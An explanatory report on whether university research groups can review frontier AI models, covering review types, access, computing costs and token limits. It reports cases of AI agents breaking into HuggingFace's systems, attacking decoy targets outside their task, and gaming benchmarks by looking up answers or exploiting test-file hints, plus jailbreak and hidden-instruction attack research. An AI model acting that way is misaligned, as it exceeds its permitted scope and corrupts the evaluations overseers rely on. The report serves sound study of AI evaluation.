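# Academic research groups as reviewers of frontier AI models

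## What does it mean to review a frontier AI model, and who does it now?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a review, people outside the company that developed a model examine the model itself, its safeguards or the company's claims that it is safe. Reviewers want to know whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and some companies do this work today. University research groups also do part of it, and it is an open question how much more they could take on.

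Pressure for outside review grew in 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) links the recent calls for it to lawsuits over harm from chatbots and to incidents such as autonomous OpenAI agents breaking into the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Questions remain, however, about the state of the science and the field's independence.

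### Basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model that the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested shortly before its release in September 2026, clearly met this definition. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because others overtake it.

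A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run, alter and inspect the model. Llama 70B is an open-weight model because anyone may download its weights, of which there are about 70 billion. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders use Claude through an API, a paid interface that takes in a question or instruction and returns the model's output. Reviewers call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some extra controls or information, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity.

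A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. With several checkpoints, a reviewer could see, for example, whether the ability to find software flaws grew slowly or appeared late and suddenly. Reviewers may also test a different version from the one the public gets, because a developer may keep changing the model in the weeks before release, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

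Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has one with more than 280 open-ended biology questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% on it, which provides a baseline for judging a model's score. A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. AISI found that in late 2024, adding the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or split up a task) raised the average success rate on a set of programming problems by almost 40%. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort, and in the second case they could miss a dangerous ability.

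### Six kinds of review work

Testing for dangerous capabilities before release is the best-known kind of review. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR API access for ten business days, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR ran a few tests, including one in which the model does open-ended research and writes it up, but based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with each of two Claude models in 2025, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or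 repeat failed tests.

Testing safeguards is a different job, in which the reviewer plays the attacker. A safeguard may be training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a separate filter that blocks them. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for some types of malicious request, the expert effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Better safeguards make reviews more expensive, because a day of failed attacks reveals little about a system that an attacker might break in a month.

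Some reviewers check the developer's written case for a model's safety without testing the model themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out a chain of numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. (Misalignment means that a model uses its abilities against human intentions.) The reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the claims, as a referee would for a journal article. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight".

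METR went further in reviewing the section on AI that automates research, using extensive non-public data and a private version of the text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was part of a larger assessment that took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's earlier review of the matching section in Anthropic's February report was blunter, finding that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). METR had non-public material for that review too. Two cases don't prove that such material made the difference, but a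 reader of the public text alone probably could not have tested the same claims as well.

Examining a model's internals means watching the activity inside the network while it works. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion weights. They varied how much internal activity a probe could see, how many queries it learned from and how large it was. Access to the first layer of internal activity was crucial, and access to further layers added little. More queries and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, deeper access did not always help, though larger probes still did. None of the four models is near today's frontier, so the result is evidence about the method but only weak evidence about any current product.

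After release, anyone with an account can test a model. This testing is cheap to start, and only at this stage can reviewers follow what happens to real users. AISI's methods, for example, include randomised trials that measure emotional dependence on AI. Testing after release is a weaker check on dangerous abilities because the safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics, as Charnock and colleagues note. Any harm may also have begun by the time the testing takes place.

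All of this depends on tests that measure what they are supposed to, and building those tests takes separate work. To judge the laboratory instructions that models write, AISI drew up a ten-point scale on which a score below five means that an essential component is missing. Staff then checked selected instructions in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were accurate. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

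The table sets out what each task needs. Its figures come from the individual reviews above and are examples, not norms.

| Review task | Access | Computing | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous capabilities before release | Unreleased model through an API, ideally a version that does not refuse requests | Many runs of the model, some of them long | Engineers, plus specialists in the danger concerned | One week in some 2025 cases; ten business days for Mythos 5.1; at least 20 for most evaluations under the EU code |
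| Testing safeguards | The public product at least; for targeted attacks, the filters' responses too | Light for attacks by hand, heavier for automated ones | Experienced attackers | Rises with the strength of the safeguards |
| Checking a written risk report | The unredacted report; for a deep check, internal data and interviews | Little | Three named reviewers for the light check; about 2.5 full-time for the deep assessment | Eleven weeks for the deep assessment |
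| Examining internals | Weights, or a secure route to internal activity | Enough chips to run the whole model | Machine-learning researchers | Open-ended for open-weight models; otherwise the developer decides |
| Testing after release | The public product or API | Bought from the developer by the query | One researcher, or a team for trials with human subjects | No deadline, but results age as the product changes |
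| Building and validating tests | Existing models | Repeated trial runs | Subject experts, and laboratory staff for some tests | Long, but free of any release date |

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Five of these tasks concern a model, its safeguards or the tests for it. Only the check of a risk report examines the company itself, and that work begins to become auditing. Brundage and colleagues distinguish auditing from evaluation and verification. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing used in training. A frontier AI audit does both, against relevant standards and with deep, secure access to non-public information, and it covers the whole company: its digital systems, hardware and decision-making.

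Testing a model and auditing the company that built it can give different results. If a model shows no hacking ability in any test but its weights sit on a poorly guarded server, the test result is still valid, but the company should fail its audit. A company can also use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders can test a product. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators, insurers or certification firms that would gain from a market in audits. That is a reason to be careful with their view of how much auditing is needed, but the distinction between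 testing a model and auditing a company doesn't depend on that view.

Some work from 2026 is already closer to auditing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which no test of a single model could settle. The evaluators used about fifteen interviews and internal data on headcount, computing and AI use, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although METR concedes that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

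### Who does the work now

Developers' own teams test first, and outside reviewers often start from their results. Anthropic's August report is a current example of a developer's review, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. AISI, a government institute, has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and studied more than 30 of them in its first two years. METR, a non-profit evaluator, took no payment for its work on Mythos 5.1. Commercial reviewers include Artificial Analysis, which publishes comparisons of AI models. University reviewers include Goyal and colleagues, two of whom work at Carnegie Mellon and one at Stanford. They needed no developer's permission for their study because they chose open-weight models.

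Embedded evaluation is a newer arrangement that spans these types. Outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, as three researchers did for six days at OpenAI after the HuggingFace breach. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators from several organisations with different expertise and to give them the same access as its own senior risk staff. They add that embedding should complement, not replace, wider access for independent researchers.

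### Why universities

A large share of those signatories are professors, and the range of their fields is one reason to propose universities as reviewers. The AI Evaluator Forum lists a law professor, a specialist in technology and brain development, and a scholar from a centre for nuclear disarmament, along with computer scientists. Reviewing a model that gives advice on medicine, law and chemistry requires people who can tell when the advice is wrong, and few evaluators could keep experts in so many fields on staff.

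Another reason to involve academics is that there are many of them. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access to a large body of outside auditors with less access and more independence, and universities could provide many of those outside auditors. Academics also have a tradition of open criticism, in which they publish their methods and rivals try to refute the results. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders partly because close-knit company teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. But their plan relies on private auditing organisations, both for-profit and non-profit, which could bring in missing expertise through subcontracts and consortia.

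There are several reasons to doubt that university groups can review frontier models well. They may lack the computing power for a thorough test, and developers may refuse them the weights, or any access before release. A grant may arrive after the model it was meant for is out of date. Academics may advance their careers more by developing a new method than by carefully checking someone else's model. Developers may limit what reviewers can publish. The companies under review may also hire a group's best people or fund its research.

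## What reviewing have university groups done so far?

University groups have done a good deal of review work, but much more of some tasks than of others. They build tests that developers run on their own models, and have found serious faults in tests that many people relied on. They also test models after release, but before release academics mostly take part as individual experts or suppliers of data.

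### Building tests

The clearest examples of university tests that developers have adopted are in computer security. For *CyberGym* (2025), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model gets a written description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. When the test came out that June, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. The group also found 34 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) and 18 old patches that were incomplete.

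Developers report results on such tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In it, the company explains that it has retired CyberGym because models now score so high that the test hardly separates them. The card came out fifteen months after the test.

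By then Berkeley researchers had harder tests ready. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test whether a model can find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it. ExploitGym starts from 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a secret. Anthropic credits ExploitGym to Berkeley researchers, with collaborators at a Max Planck institute, two other American universities, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic itself.

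OpenAI also ran ExploitGym, as one of four public tests, before concluding that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Developers' help probably makes a test more likely to suit the newest models and to be adopted, but it also means that the companies under review helped to write it. Anthropic had the tested model judge whether each successful attack used the intended flaw, which is another reason for someone outside the company to repeat the test.

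Running a hacking test can be dangerous. According to OpenAI, difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the HuggingFace break-in. The company later planted decoy targets near some of the hardest problems to see whether a model would attack systems outside its task. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An updated version of ExploitGym keeps the model offline throughout each run. A university group running such tests on a frontier model therefore needs people who can isolate a network properly as well as people who understand security flaws.

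A group at the University of Illinois built *CVE-Bench* (2025) from 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. Each task includes a copy of the vulnerable application and a reference attack that proves the task is possible. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, cites a top score of 12.5% in the original experiments of March 2025 and a score of 90% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's figure is for version 1.0. A later audit found design faults in that version, which version 2.0 corrects. The faults may have inflated the 90%, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench as saturated in September 2026.

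Both companies also use ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May 2026. Brumley has long taught computer security at Carnegie Mellon University, though neither company describes the test as a university project. The test contains 41 flaws in V8 and gives credit for each of 16 steps towards a full attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, while Mythos 5.1 completed the attack in 222 of 410 runs. These figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI also suspects that memory inflated Astra's score. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built its own version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

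Developers also use university tests for less dangerous subjects. Anthropic's September card includes BBQ, a test of demographic bias from New York University, and three variants of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that Princeton researchers released in 2023.

### Testing models after release

Academics have also run tests on many models and published the comparisons, most thoroughly in a project led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as agents, meaning the models worked through tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The team made 21,730 runs on nine existing benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, which cost about $40,000. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the best at the time, and cheaper ones such as DeepSeek R1.

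Much of the work was engineering. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. The team wrote software that divides the runs among hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours. The software also made fairer comparisons possible. Earlier researchers had run only two of the nine benchmarks with the same scaffold on four or more of these models, so many published scores reflected differences in scaffolds as well as models.

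Surprisingly, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's small o4-mini model scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

For anyone who relies on such benchmarks, the logs were more important than the scores, because they revealed problems that could not be seen in the final scores. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the logs of four benchmarks for odd behaviour. Some agents had looked up the answers on HuggingFace instead of solving the task, and others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had leaked data, which made its results worthless. The team noticed only after paying for the runs, and threw those results out. The instructions for AssistantBench, a web-browsing test, told agents not to guess, and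 some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers they had found.

The leaderboard has clear limits as a safety review. Kapoor and colleagues left out cybersecurity, and none of their nine benchmarks was designed to measure how much a model could help with weapons. Most results come from a single run of each task, so a gap of a few points between two models may be chance. When Ndzomga (2026) collected the leaderboard's data for *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, it had 242 evaluations, which cost about $46,000 in total, with no more than two scaffolds per benchmark.

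Ndzomga, who had also worked on the leaderboard, asked whether reviewers could learn as much from fewer tasks. He kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that solve it. This is largest when *p* is one half and small when nearly all agents solve the task or nearly all fail it. His rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and kept the rankings largely intact. When he predicted results for scaffolds missing from the data, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

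Predictions of the actual scores were less reliable. The best method explained 90% of the variation with familiar scaffolds but only 65% with new ones. A customer choosing between two products mainly needs the ranking, but a safety reviewer usually needs the score to judge whether a model has passed some level of danger. Even the safest model on a list may have passed it.

### Finding faults in the tests

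In *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. Only 16% of the benchmark studies used statistical methods to compare models.

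The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, is more practical. It is used to check whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the relevant ability, and whether the grader correctly separates success from failure. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. TAU-bench, for example, counted some empty responses as successes. Zhu had also led the work on CVE-Bench, and the group reduced that benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33% by applying the checklist. One would hope for such self-correction from academic reviewers, but developers may keep using the old version of a test, as OpenAI's use of version 1.0 shows.

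Some faults in a test appear only when a very strong model takes it. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably identify the cause of a crash, and reported an improvement to the maintainer. In one of OpenAI's private biology tests, the model had to pick out the working proteins from sets of five without being told how many worked. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". Developers can find such mistakes by reading the transcripts of unreleased models. University groups rarely have those transcripts, so their tests may go into use with faults they could not have found.

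### Internals, safeguards and risk reports

Academics who study model internals depend largely on open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues used them to study lie-detecting probes, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared academic computing service, lets other groups do similar work. Probes are useful on frontier models too. Anthropic uses one on Claude's internal activity to screen for hacking requests, and OpenAI has a comparable system that pauses an answer when the activity looks dangerous. But outside groups can't check how well either probe works without access to those models.

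Academics have a strong record of attacking safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, published an automatic method for finding strings of text that make a model ignore its safety training. They found the strings using open-weight models, and many also worked on commercial chatbots. Zou and Kolter later took this expertise into a company, Gray Swan, which they helped to found and which now tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI. In one of its tests, 1,810 attacks hid instructions in material that the model would read while working. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

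METR did the in-depth reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and no university group has done a comparable review. Academics have long experience judging whether evidence supports a conclusion, but much of the evidence behind these reports is confidential.

### Academics in testing before release

Developers often rely on academic knowledge before release without asking a university to lead a review. For GPT-6 Astra, an academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished measurements of how well three newly described bat coronaviruses could enter cells using receptors from 35 mammals. The model had to predict these results, which it could not have seen in training. OpenAI's provisional warning level was a score of 0.75, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and the model's best score was 0.45. The academics had done the experiment for their own research, and OpenAI designed and ran the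 test of the model.

Experts also test models and serve as a standard of comparison. Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. A panel of this size can miss or exaggerate a danger when its members disagree this much. Anthropic gives the experts' fields but not their employers, so it is unclear how many work at universities.

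In a separate exercise run with the company Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists did notice technical problems that the model had missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes. Anthropic's other testers similarly found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This is an argument for including subject experts in a review, even when non-experts using the model produce work that looks almost as good.

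Most organisations that lead outside tests are non-profits, companies or government institutes. The table lists the main outside testers for six releases. The 2025 entries come from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, and the 2026 entries come from the system cards.

| Model | Main outside testers before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft's testing team, and the American and British government institutes |
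| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed organisations, including companies and civil society groups |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed private organisations |

None of the named testers is a university group. The same is true of two other Anthropic releases, for which Anthropic cites METR's tests of research ability for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and AISI's hacking tests for Claude Opus 5 in July. The evidence is weaker for Google and xAI, the developers of Gemini and Grok, because a university could be among their unnamed testers. Academics may also work for the named organisations as employees or subcontractors, but no developer publicly credits a university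 group with leading a test of one of these models.

### Lack of skill or lack of opportunity?

A lack of scientific skill is unlikely to explain this absence. Designing ExploitGym was probably at least as demanding as running it on a new model, and two leading developers trust it enough to use it in safety decisions. Not all the outside reviews are very large, either. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5.1, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A university group with experienced security researchers could probably supply that much labour if it could start at the right moment.

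Opportunity seems to matter more, since developers decide who tests their models. OpenAI writes that it works with its private attack testers across several launches so that they learn its policies and safeguards. This is sensible, but it favours organisations that already work with OpenAI. The terms may also deter academics. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything about the period before release. The EU code of practice accepts academic as well as professional expertise in an outside evaluator, so European rules don't exclude academics.

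Access only partly explains which reviews university groups have done. Nobody needed a developer's permission to add a hacking test to the Princeton leaderboard, and anyone can write a critique of a public risk report. Academics also choose their projects, and they have more often built new tests than kept checking each new model. The published record contains no clear case of a university group being asked to assemble engineers at a few days' notice, test an unreleased model and deliver a report by a fixed date, so it is uncertain whether one could.

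## How much computing does a review need, and how much do universities have?

A university group that gained access to a new model would still have to pay for the tests. Reviewers can either pay a developer to run its model or run a model on their own machines, and a budget for one rarely helps with the other.

### Renting a model and running one

A reviewer who uses an API pays by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and the model runs on the developer's computers. Running a model independently requires its weights and enough GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Having GPUs does not make it cheaper to test a closed model such as Claude. A group with API credit but no GPUs needs a shared service to study the internals of an open-weight model.

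For closed models, testing dangerous capabilities, safeguards and released products mostly requires API tokens, while examining internals requires GPUs. Some attacks on safeguards, such as Zou and Kolter's, require both.

Tests of whether AI can do AI research also need both, because the model under test has to run experiments. *InferenceBench* (2026), from research groups in Tübingen, gives each agent two hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, to make a small language model run as fast as possible. Fifteen agents attempted four versions of the task three times each, for a total of 180 runs and up to 360 H100-hours, plus API fees. The full 360 hours would cost about $900 at $2.50 an hour, the rate in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). In *Video2World* (2026), where agents write interactive simulations from videos, testing nine methods took 286 hours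 on a cheaper GPU and about $9,700 in API fees, which made up most of the cost.

### What universities have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. Respondents typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines.

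Universities could save money by buying chips instead of renting them. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Buying makes sense for a group that trains its own models, but it leaves little cash for API fees. The survey is small and dated. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, and about 60% of them were PhD students, who may not know their supervisors' full budgets.

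*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, although a few very large projects raised the average to 46, and a project took about five months. Only 16.5% of the papers reported how many GPUs they used. Where the study could compare a paper with its first author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they had reported, often for experiments left out of the paper. Four GPUs is therefore probably too low an estimate for a whole project.

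Hao and colleagues did not find a strong link between the number of GPUs a paper used and whether it came from a university or a company. This is only limited reassurance about universities' resources, because a count of GPUs treats an old chip and a new one as equal. When Hao and colleagues measured calculations per second instead, the papers that used the most computing came mostly from companies. Almost all the papers had passed peer review, so the data can't show which projects academics never attempted because they lacked the machines.

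A newer study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), does find a difference. It covered 13,921 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2025, and those with industry authors reported more computing power even after adjustment for year, conference and topic. Among papers that named their chips, median capacity rose from 91 trillion calculations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the peak speed of four A100s. The best-equipped fifth of papers had over 80% of the computing power but only about 30% of the citations, so modest equipment doesn't prevent influential research. But researchers can choose questions that suit their machines, whereas a reviewer has to work with the model under review, however much computing it needs.

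Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a typical group could repeat the lie-detector study by Goyal and colleagues. Some open-weight models have reached a trillion weights, and a model of that size needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. Running it would take at least 13 of these chips, more than a single eight-chip machine contains, so many of the academics in the 2024 survey could not have done it with the hardware they had. National programmes such as the American NAIRR lend larger machines to some groups.

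### Why it costs more to test the best models

The cost of a test is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

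Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote far more tokens while reasoning. Both trends can hold because they concern different models. Reviewers of frontier models have to test the new one, so they can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, as a company that needs only last year's quality can.

At September 2026 prices, Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $3.76 per task on Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, up from $3.14 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by three quarters, but the newer model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task, even though Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model can therefore be cheaper to test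 than its rival, so the rise of 3 to 18 times a year does not necessarily apply to every new model.

The type of test makes an even bigger difference. *CFAgentBench* (2026) consists of 40 short tasks in construction finance. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), agents write computer-checked proofs in advanced mathematics and may spend up to $200 on each. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve AI models and other software. The table compares the API cost of testing one model on each, with some figures calculated from the published averages.

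| Test | Attempts per model | Cost per attempt | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | 200 | $0.18–0.29 | $35–57 for two Claude models, estimated from list prices |
| *Video2World* | 222 | About $14 for the two dearest models | About $3,100 |
| Li and colleagues | 108 | $3.90–89.90, depending on the model | About $420–9,700 |
| Arnal and colleagues | 341 | About $41 on average | About $14,000 on average |

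Ordinary programming tests fall in between. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of a software benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Studies of behaviour can be much cheaper than tests of ability. The main experiments in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which test whether models notice they are being evaluated, would cost about $2,627 to repeat and need only API access.

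Repeating tests multiplies all these costs. Hugging Face estimates that running every task eight times would raise the cost of the Princeton leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. Some tests need more repeats than others. Arnal and colleagues ran 72 of their mathematics problems three times with each of two models, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. On TAU-bench, by contrast, Hugging Face cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs instead of just one.

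Researchers sometimes cite cost as a reason for not repeating an evaluation, even when the amount is small. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of false statements by scientific agents, reports no error bars and gives the "prohibitive" cost of testing ten models as the reason. The whole evaluation cost about $350, so two more rounds would have added about $700. Either the group had almost no money for computing or repeats were not a high priority.

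### How a spending limit can hide a model's ability

Most testers limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, which keeps costs down but may stop the agent before it finds the answer. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points.

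By July AISI could express the effect in terms of a model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a university group that stopped at 2.5 million would have reported that every model failed.

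Long tasks need many steps. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work can take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are usually the ones that matter most in a safety review.

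The companion paper tests whether this holds outside hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. They noted the point at which each run first reached its final score. The score at a limit of *t* tokens is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of *s* over all runs that reached their final score within *t* tokens,

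where *N* is the number of runs and *s* is a run's final score. One set of long runs thus gives an estimate for every lower limit as well, at no extra cost.

Going beyond the usual limits added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions. It added about one point or less on two programming benchmarks and almost nothing on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI's July article reports a much larger gain for programming, around 25%, when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Testers already allow programming agents several million tokens, so most of that gain shows up in ordinary tests.

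The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The set-up was also generous, because agents could submit up to 999 answers and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, agents also got feedback on whether each answer was correct. That is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice gets no such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it.

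Other studies have found clearer limits to the benefit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten models plateaued as they worked longer. AISI kept long runs going by compressing the agent's record of its earlier work. That study left out such methods, which may explain much of the disagreement. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets, extra tokens helped less in one long session than in separate attempts. Large token limits are therefore easiest to justify for hacking and hard mathematics, while a reviewer of medical answers can probably save money with smaller ones.

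### A worked budget

The budget below is for a university group that wants to test one model's hacking ability. It follows AISI's methods where possible and leaves out salaries, the cost of writing the tasks and the servers that host the targets.

| Item | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 71 | 71 | Size of AISI's set of short hacking tasks |
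| Repeats | 5 | 5 | As in McFadyen and colleagues |
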